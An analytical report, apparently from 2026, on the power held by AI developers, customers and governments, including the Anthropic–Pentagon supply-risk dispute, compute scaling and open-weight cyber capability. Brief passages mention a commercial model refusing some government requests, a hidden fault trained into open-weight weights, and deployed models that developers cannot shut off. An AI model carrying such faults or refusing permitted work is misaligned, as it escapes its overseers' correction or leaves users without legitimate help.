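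A developer has leverage over customers who cannot switch quickly. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude to the company with less than a week's notice, and Windsurf had to find capacity elsewhere at once. More often, developers use this leverage to press customers on price. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic takes a hard line on discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought, and that this has given OpenAI an opening to offer better terms.

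Large customers also have leverage. Anthropic's five biggest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of more than $1.6 billion each, so losing several at once would do it serious financial harm.

Customers also coped when they temporarily lost access to two models. In June 2026 Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models, to comply with an American export-control order. Its annualized revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by the end of July, so most customers must have switched to other models, presumably often other versions of Claude. Losing every Claude model at once would be much harder on them. A company with a tested second supplier might recover in days, while one that has built Claude deep into a larger system could need something like DoorDash's six months.

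## Military and government integration

Armed forces and intelligence agencies set more conditions for AI suppliers than most businesses do, so a developer that has met them may have an advantage over a rival with an equally good model. But a government can also ban or restrict the companies it buys from. Both facts mattered in 2026 in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

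### From a model to a military tool

Suppose an analyst wants a model to read intelligence reports and flag possible missile launchers. The reports are on a classified network, so the analyst can't paste them into a public chatbot. The developer's staff and premises need security clearance. The model has to run in a data center approved for secret material, and engineers have to connect it to the databases and command software the analyst uses. The military then tests it, trains people to use it and decides which of its suggestions they may act on. A contract specifies the model's permitted uses.

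The ordinary commercial version of an AI model may not be suitable for government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic makes a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security work.

The best official evidence on timing is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out Anthropic's history with the government. The other times in the table come from the department's announcements and a strategy memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026.

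| Step | Evidence on how long it takes |
|---|---|
| Clearance for the company | 18 months of vetting for Anthropic |
| Approved hosting | About eight months from the announcement that Grok would join GenAI.mil, the military's chatbot platform, to its arrival |
| Links to data and command systems | Six years from the start of Project Maven, an intelligence analysis project, to a permanent program |
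| Testing a new version | A target of 30 days from public release to deployment |
| Contract terms | About five months of talks with Anthropic, which failed |
| Staff training and doctrine | No separate figure, but Maven's six years include some of both |

These steps overlap, so the total time is less than their sum. A developer can also save time by working through a company that already has approval. Palantir, which makes data analysis software for the military, began offering Claude on its own system for secret material in November 2024. Claude received direct approval for sensitive but unclassified work seven months later.

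### Models on American defense networks

Palantir runs the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images with other intelligence and uses AI to sort and analyze them. Claude was its main language model. In March 2026 Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities* described Claude as the only commercial AI system approved for classified use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had signed agreements with the department in mid-2025, each worth up to $200 million, but the other three did not yet have Anthropic's level of access to classified networks.

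By the fall of 2026 the position had reversed:

| Developer | Where the military uses its models | Route | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Maven and GenAI.mil | Palantir for Maven | Intelligence analysis, staff work |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | Maven and GenAI.mil | Palantir for Maven | Intelligence analysis, staff work |
| Google | GenAI.mil; in tests on classified systems in June | Agreement with the department | Staff work |
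| Anthropic | Removed by October | Formerly Palantir and other partners | Formerly intelligence analysis and research |

The Maven entries come from Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), and the entry for Google's tests comes from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The stated purposes are vague and probably leave out the most sensitive uses. For example, Anthropic's terms for the military also allowed offensive cyber operations.

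Making a model available on a military network doesn't guarantee that people can do much with it. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer achieved as much as four hours on government systems. This twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, but if accurate, it would be far larger than any gap between the leading models. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect the model to an email inbox. Access may vary, since a military team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents that July.

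### The Anthropic dispute

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The department held that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Officials also said they had no plans for either use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of something the military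 depends on.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or make it provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger or as indispensable.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, but on March 4 his negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

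Anthropic sued in two courts because the designation rested on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an adversary, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin also said the department was free to choose another supplier. Anthropic had also argued that the department could simply stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

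The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the other case, under a broader law from 2018. It refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it two to one on September 25. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers anyone who could manipulate a product so that it stops working as the military needs, even with good intentions. Anthropic said it had no way to switch off a deployed model. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't use old versions forever.

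Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about deception and subversion, and that Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

The exclusion from military systems therefore remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still waiting for an answer in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal the California ruling.

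### How fast the military replaced Claude

In early March the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, by about the start of September. On September 10 Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved "months ago." Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), carrying a BBC report, confirmed on October 5 that the military had stopped using Claude. The removal took about seven months, roughly a month longer than planned. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

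Seven months is quick for the military. It was possible partly because Palantir's software already had connections to intelligence data and trained users, so much of the work was replacing the model inside it. The replacements came from companies that already had agreements with the department and models of similar ability. The president had ordered the change, which presumably moved it ahead of other work. Anthropic had also offered to help with the transition, and the military could keep using Claude until a replacement was ready. If a supplier's models had stopped working overnight, some military systems would have been without a model for weeks or months.

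It is less clear whether the replacements work as well. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster than ChatGPT or Claude. But he had led the department's side of the dispute, and the department has published no comparison of the analysts' work before and after the switch.

Michael also said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, because the leading model changes so often. The military now has at least two models in Maven, so replacing either should be easier next time. Accreditation seems to protect approved suppliers from outsiders much more than from one another. If vetting a company without a clearance took as long as vetting Anthropic did, the military could have replaced Claude twice before that company was ready to compete directly.

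### Federal control over new models

The government's influence over developers goes beyond what it buys. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI models and cybersecurity. The order calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Just Security points out that the order creates no licensing requirement and invokes no law that would allow one.

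On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but American customers lost access too. The models came back on July 1. On June 26, while they were still unavailable, OpenAI confirmed that it would limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to users the government had vetted. RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure and that the company said such limits should not become the long-term default.

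Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, written the day after the withdrawal, suggested that the government was continuing its feud with Anthropic rather than responding to a real danger. But OpenAI had cooperated with the military, so the restrictions on it make a feud less likely to be the whole explanation. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats the OpenAI restrictions as evidence of an industry-wide policy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concludes that the voluntary program is really a licensing system.

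Just Security expects courts to block any compulsory permit system with no legal basis, but courts can't do that until a developer sues, and both companies complied instead. The government reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner notes that outsiders still don't know which models it covers or whether developers may share those models with other governments.

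A review before release could also narrow the gap between leaders and followers. If an American leader had to hold back each new model for an extra 30 days and Moonshot did not, the leader would lose about a third of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured. It could still use the model internally, so its lead in research might not shrink.

### China's armed forces

Most public evidence about the Chinese military's use of AI comes from its purchasing notices. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense companies and research institutes were prominent among the winners, but many private firms and universities also won contracts.

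There is much less evidence about particular models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had found a dozen military tenders that year mentioning DeepSeek and only one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. In June, an American official had told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the purchasing records of the military and its suppliers. The two DeepSeek counts cover different periods and buyers, so they don't necessarily conflict.

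A tender shows what a unit wanted to buy, which may be very different from what it received or uses in operations. Some of the mentions may concern ordinary office software, and secret purchases may leave no public notice. The evidence is at least a year old. It supports the claim that parts of the Chinese military want to use DeepSeek's models, but it can't show how many people use them or how well they work.

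A Chinese unit can also run an open-weight model, including an American one, on a closed network and ignore the license. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early version of Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. If Anthropic had released Claude's weights, it could not have stopped anyone from getting another copy, and its two restrictions would have been very hard to enforce.

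However, downloading a model is only the first step. Bresnick (2024) found in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that Chinese defense experts worried about poor data, weak networks and inadequate testing. Some of the same problems make capable models hard to use in the United States. So parity in models does not mean parity between the two militaries, but public evidence is too weak to say how far apart they are.

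The Chinese government has more formal control over its developers than the American government does. Since August 2023 it has required companies to register many public chatbots and pass a security assessment that covers what the chatbot may say. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. A 2017 law also requires organizations to support state intelligence work. The James Madison Institute describes the Chinese system as a veto over AI products and warns that American review before release could become similar. Anthropic could sue its government and win in one of two courts, while a Chinese developer that publicly refused the military would have little hope of that. But neither government can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

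### Who holds the power

Integration could make a developer more powerful. When a model summarizes intelligence, its developer's training decisions can affect what commanders notice. A government that depends on one supplier has reason to protect it and give it good terms. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in the same meeting where he threatened the company, and the military kept using Claude for months after calling it a risk.

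Integration may instead turn the developer into an instrument of the state, and the evidence from the dispute mostly supports this view. According to the District Court, Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, change a deployed model or shut one down. Its restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could influence future versions through training, but the military and its cloud providers tested each version before using it. A hidden change might get past those tests, but it would be sabotage, and a developer would risk its whole business if anyone found out.

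The government's power over Anthropic was much greater than its spending suggested. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. But Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, because military contractors would have to stop using Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. The California ruling blocked the ban on all business with contractors, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing. A smaller company might not have survived until the first court order.

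Benchmark parity contributed to this imbalance. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and he turned out to be largely right over the following months. Anthropic had more leverage when it offered something the government could not easily get elsewhere. In April, it gave selected organizations early access to its Mythos model for finding and fixing security flaws. Senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using the model. The department was defending its designation of Anthropic in court at the time.

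None of this limits what the AI systems themselves could do with military access. A developer isolated from its deployed model can't interfere with it, even to switch it off if it misbehaves. The military would have to notice the problem and cut the model's access itself. It could probably cut access in a single system within hours, but finding every system that contained the model might take much longer, as the delay in removing Claude suggests.

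The government's ability to choose among suppliers also depends on some of them accepting terms that others refuse. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but only in a personal capacity. If their employers had insisted on the same two restrictions as Anthropic, Hegseth would have had no comparable American model to switch to, and the three companies, whose models have nearly equal benchmark scores, would have had more power over the military together than any of them had alone.

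## How fast a follower could scale up

A follower that is short of machines today may have plenty in a year or two. The shortage matters less if the follower can end it quickly, or if others can run its model on their own machines in the meantime.

### Latent and mobilized power

Scholars of international relations distinguish the forces a state has from the forces it could raise. In *The War Potential of Nations* (1956), the economist Klaus Knorr wrote that a country's war potential depends on its economic capacity, administrative skill and will to fight. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer uses the narrower term "latent power" for the wealth and population a state can draw on to build military forces. A state can have far more latent power than mobilized power, as the United States did in the late 19th century, when it had the world's largest economy and a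 small army.

A follower at benchmark parity already has the model, and may lack only machines to run it, customers to pay for it and permission to act in their systems. These take very different amounts of time to get. SpaceX handed Anthropic a data center within about a month, but Anthropic's vetting for classified work took 18 months. A follower that got ten times as many chips could use them for its own research almost at once, but it might wait years before a bank or an army let its agents do anything important.

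### Renting, buying and building

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimates how long a developer has to wait for computing power. The amounts in the table show roughly how much a developer is investing in computing when each step becomes its main obstacle, not the price of the step.

| Main obstacle | Investment in computing | Lead time |
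|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A developer can rent up to a few thousand chips within days. To rent more, it has to find an owner with chips to spare and outbid everyone else who wants them. In June 2026, Reflection AI, a startup that develops open-weight models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). In two larger deals, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, and Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 (Fortune, 2026). Google's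 chips are presumably newer. At those prices, $150 million a month would rent between 18,000 and 39,000 chips.

Buying tens of thousands of chips typically takes about half a year, if the manufacturers have them. According to Epoch AI, the main limits on production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor. Spending more cannot quickly raise production, so a follower that buys more chips mostly takes them from another buyer. Chinese developers also face American export controls.

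A data center usually takes one or two years to build, though SpaceXAI built its first Colossus data center, in Memphis, in 122 days. Even a leading developer can face long delays. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to be finished in March 2026. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) reports that the site may not have full power until mid-2027, and that operational and financial problems ended a plan to add nearly a gigawatt to its 1.2 gigawatts.

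Building is also expensive. Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. Forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, so matching either one could cost a follower as much as $250 billion.

Sources disagree about whether it could borrow that much. The Information called capital the main bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from companies that rent out chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that it is not, based on Anthropic's experience. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion of debt for a program that Anthropic had announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion.

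But Anthropic had help that many followers would lack. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on them if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the buildings. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of the chip debt, which Broadcom backed, and 8.5% on a smaller part that it didn't. Some of that difference is because investors in the smaller part are repaid last. A follower with less revenue and no such partner would probably pay more or fail to raise the money.

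Anthropic also had to wait for its machines after getting the loans. Lenders are releasing the money for chips in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. Epoch considers sites with a large power connection, permits and equipment to be the scarce resource. Anthropic's program uses five sites from several developers so that construction can proceed at all of them simultaneously.

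### Taking machines from other uses

A large parent company can skip most of this wait by moving machines from other uses to its AI laboratory. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 and that DeepMind was using about 1.6 million of them. If Google had given DeepMind all of them, the laboratory would have had about 2.5 times as much computing power. Meta could have roughly doubled its laboratory's computing power in the same way.

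Google would have to abandon its cloud customers and switch off the systems that choose advertisements, at enormous cost. A leader that quadruples its computing power every year grows 2.5-fold in about eight months, so Google's one-time gain would make up for about eight months of the leader's growth.

A government could do something similar on a national scale. If Beijing had assigned all of China's AI chips to Moonshot at the end of 2025, Moonshot would have had slightly more computing power than OpenAI, and no other Chinese company could have trained or run a model. OpenAI's computing power has grown a lot since then.

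Governments can also speed up new construction by approving permits and paying in advance. Epoch's analysis of lead times mentions an "AI Manhattan Project" as one way to shorten them, but finds little evidence on how much time extra money would save. China's latest Five-Year Plan shows some signs of a stronger push towards advanced AI. But factories that can make enough good chips would still take years to build, and the American government could give similar help to its country's leading AI developers.

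### The Colossus 1 rental

The largest known transfer of computing power between developers went to a leader, Anthropic. The company had planned for tenfold growth in 2026. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that its chief executive told a conference that revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. In May, Anthropic rented all of the Colossus 1 data center from SpaceX. Its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* says the deal would give it more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code for paying customers the day it announced the deal.

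Epoch estimates that Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had roughly twice as much computing power as SpaceXAI. Transferring Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic at that point would have raised the ratio to nearly five to one. SpaceXAI was also expanding its second site, Colossus 2, towards 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so it was far from giving up on developing its own models.

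SpaceX had technical reasons to rent out Colossus 1. It had wanted to train its best models on three sites at once, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in 凤凰网's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026). The other two sites were more than ten miles away, and aging network equipment added to the delays between them. Colossus 1 also had a mixture of old and new chips. Machines that train a model together must stay synchronized, so the older chips slowed down the newer ones. Anthropic could avoid the synchronization problem by using the site to answer customers, since that work does not require distant sites to stay synchronized.

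Anthropic could also earn more from the chips. Elon Musk told SpaceX's staff that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores, according to a New York Times report cited in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic has since ordered more capacity and will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the last of it in December, about 20 times what Reflection agreed to pay. SpaceX has meanwhile cut back its own AI work, for example by disbanding the team behind Grok's image generator (Kitson, 2026, *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*).

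In Knorr's terms, SpaceX had the economic capacity but had trouble organizing it, and then found a more profitable use for it. SpaceX can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, and Musk has said it might need the capacity back if computing becomes very scarce. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reports that the contract could be worth up to $84.5 billion to SpaceX, a strong reason to keep it. But a company that has rented out its machines can become a serious competitor again much faster than one that has to build them.

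### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose a leader has *G* times as much computing power as a follower. Each year the leader's computing power grows by a factor of *l* and the follower's by a factor of *f*. After *t* years the gap is *G* × (*l*/*f*)^*t*. The follower has caught up when the gap equals 1, which takes

*t* = ln *G* ÷ ln(*f*/*l*)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows the result for a tenfold gap and a leader that grows fourfold a year.

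| Follower's growth per year | Years to catch up |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | Never; the gap is 18-fold after two years |
| 4-fold | Never; the gap stays tenfold |
| 5-fold | 10.3 |
| 6-fold | 5.7 |
| 8-fold | 3.3 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 |

A leader can realistically quadruple its computing power in a year. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that spending on computing grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Computing power tends to grow faster than spending because chips keep getting better for the price.

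The world's installed computing power only tripled in 2025, so an owner of chips whose computing power grew at that average rate was falling behind the leaders. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. There are no good growth figures for Moonshot or DeepSeek. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would need a lot of outside money to grow eightfold a year.

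SpaceXAI is probably the best example of a follower scaling up fast. It went from a little over 100,000 H100s when Colossus opened in 2024 to about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is roughly a sixfold increase in 15 months, which only kept pace with OpenAI.

Growing eightfold every year for 3.3 years would be much harder. By the time the follower caught up, the leader would have 100 times the computing power it started with, and the follower would have 1,000 times. A small developer can sometimes grow eightfold in a year by signing one large rental contract, but to do it again the next year, it needs a contract eight times as large.

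Shorter lead times could still help followers. Epoch roughly estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds a year to the wait for more. A follower with $1 billion to spend can get its chips in six months, while a leader with $30 billion has to wait for power plants. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two growth rates, so if the leader slowed to doubling its computing power each year while the follower quadrupled its own, a tenfold gap would also close in 3.3 years.

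For now, the leaders have avoided much of this delay by ordering early. Anthropic has agreements for 5 gigawatts of capacity from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027, and up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon. A follower that grows large enough to threaten the leaders will face the same long waits, perhaps with fewer orders already in place.

The leaders' growth also has a limit. Anthropic and OpenAI together probably had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch calculates that if they started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their computing power could grow little faster than the world total unless they caused the world to build chips faster. Spending on AI infrastructure was already approaching $1 trillion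 a year in 2026, so Epoch doubts that the recent pace can last unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

A ceiling would stop the gap from widening but would not close it. If the two leaders split 80% equally, a single follower that controlled all the rest would still have only half as much as either leader. It could gain further only by taking some of the leaders' share of new chips, and the leaders would probably have more money to bid.

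### Whether efficiency can replace machines

A follower could also try to get more out of each chip. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether this could offset a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. That is a realistic gap, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

A shortage of chips may push a follower to take risks on unusual methods that save computing. But developers usually have to test new methods at scale, which favors those with more chips, and the leading American laboratories pay young researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Epoch therefore doubts that followers find better methods faster than leaders.

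Copying the leaders' methods is easier. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving during that time. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their models. Epoch thinks that training on the outputs of rivals' models helps followers more than copying methods does, and concludes that this probably shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

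If training on a leader's outputs made a follower's computing power three times as productive, the effective gap would fall from 10 to 3.3. A follower growing twice as fast as the leader would then close it in 1.7 years instead of 3.3 years. If both grew at the same rate, the gap would stay at 3.3.

This mostly helps with training, so a follower can use it to reach and keep benchmark parity, but it does not give the follower more machines for running copies of the model. A smaller model trained this way may need less computing power to run, which would make up for part of the shortage. Epoch also expects the leaders to gain from running more AI agents on their own research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

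### Other people's machines

A developer that releases its model's weights doesn't have to own the machines that run the model. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most computing power together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, adding up Epoch's central estimates. The world had perhaps 16 million in operation, so nearly 10 million were outside those five developers' control. If the owners had used a tenth of those to run one open-weight model, they would have devoted almost as much computing power to it as Anthropic used for everything.

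Most of the 10 million chips were already doing other work, so an owner who wanted to run an open-weight model would have to give up some of that work or buy more chips. In Epoch's illustration, the share of the world's computing power outside Anthropic and OpenAI falls from 80% to 20% in five years. The computing power outside the two companies would still grow about 60-fold, because the world total grows so quickly.

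Whether these scattered machines could work together depends on the job. SpaceX's trouble in linking sites ten miles apart suggests that training one large model across thousands of unrelated data centers would be very slow with ordinary methods. Running copies of a model is much easier. Each copy needs enough fast memory in one place to hold the weights, which for a model like Kimi K2.6 means a server with eight H100s, but agents on different servers can cooperate just by sending text. While working on the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI's 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, an average of only eight or nine a second.

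Agents on scattered machines could probably work on a shared project, but somebody would have to get the owners to agree. Thousands of companies that use the same model to write code and answer customers do a great deal of work with it, but they have no common goal. A developer or a government could pay them to run a single project, but it would then be renting computing power like anyone else and would have to outbid Anthropic. A government could also order owners within its territory to take part. Volunteers might contribute machines to a cause they liked, though probably not the most expensive machines.

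Copies of one model can also behave alike without coordination, because they have the same weights. If the developer of an open-weight model trained a hidden fault into it, accidentally or on purpose, the fault could appear wherever the model was running, and each owner would have to notice it and shut down its own machines.

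## Kinds of power that need only a few copies

A developer that can run ten times as many agents as its rival can process ten times as many insurance claims. But it isn't ten times as able to break into a bank's computers, because either developer may need only one serious flaw in the bank's software. A rival with an equally good model but far fewer machines may have nearly as much of this kind of power.

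### Totals and thresholds

The economic output of AI agents mostly grows in proportion to the number of copies, at least while there is enough useful work. But when all the copies are looking for the same thing, such as a software flaw or a proof, only one has to succeed, because the discovery is worth the same no matter how many of them make it. If each copy has an independent 20% chance, ten copies succeed 89% of the time and a hundred practically always. Going from ten copies to a hundred therefore raises the value of ordinary work tenfold but the expected value of the search by only 12%. This is a threshold effect, because the result depends mainly on whether the model is good enough to succeed at all. If each copy's chance is tiny, the number of copies still matters a great deal.

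More copies also help when only the first finder benefits. If the models are equally good, a developer with ten times as many copies will usually find a particular flaw first. But no developer searches everything at once, and a smaller one can get lucky or look somewhere else. The security firm VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the startup AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. An attacker can still benefit from finding a flaw second, since it remains useful until the victim fixes it.

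### The logic of nuclear deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Russia has more than 4,000 nuclear warheads and the United Kingdom has about 225, but the UK always keeps at least one armed submarine hidden at sea. If Russia destroyed every British base, that submarine could still destroy several Russian cities. Russia's extra warheads would not protect those cities, so a country can deter an opponent that has a much larger arsenal.

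But the smaller arsenal has to survive a first strike. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that owning bombs does not deter anyone by itself. Some of them must survive a surprise attack, receive an order, reach the enemy and get through its defenses. A country with 50 hidden missiles that lost half of them in a first strike would have 25 left, while a country with 1,000 missiles at known bases that lost 99.9% of them would have one.

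A follower in AI has an easier task in one respect if it has released its model's weights. Copies then exist on so many machines that no attack could destroy them all, and a few servers are enough to run one. A follower that keeps its model closed and rents its machines is more exposed, because the machines' owner or a government could cut off its access.

In most other respects, the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. A country can test a bomb in front of its rivals and still have the rest of its arsenal, but an attacker that reveals a software flaw to make its threat believable helps the victim find and fix the flaw. The victim may also fix the flaw by chance, so the attacker can never be sure that its threat still works. Even a successful cyberattack usually does repairable damage, and its effects are hard to predict. There is no reliable defense against a large nuclear attack, whereas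 good security can stop many cyberattacks. The threshold for a successful cyberattack therefore rises as defenders improve.

Deterrence also requires the victim to know whom to punish. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a missile's launch site is usually obvious. But anyone can download an open-weight model, and a criminal gang that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. A company also cannot lawfully attack a rival, so this kind of deterrence is mainly available to governments, which could use models from their own country or elsewhere.

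### Open-weight models and cyberattacks

Cybersecurity is the best-documented case of a threshold effect in AI. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares models on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index. In October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By then the leading models scored 171. The lag of six to seven months is about twice the 93 days that Raschka measured for general ability, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

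Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates from its own tests, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), that these models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier. The upper end comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulations had no defenders, so they probably overstate how dangerous the models would be against a well-run company. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

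Followers who lag by six months still reach each level soon after the leaders. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched Anthropic's on three new and better-protected simulations, although neither completed the hardest one. The American government had briefly made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 in June. By the end of November, anyone could download a model that did about as well on these tests, and no government could withdraw it.

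A small group could also afford to run such a model. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI's longest runs cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. For someone planning an attack, an open-weight model may be more useful than a better closed one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse and ban users who attempt it.

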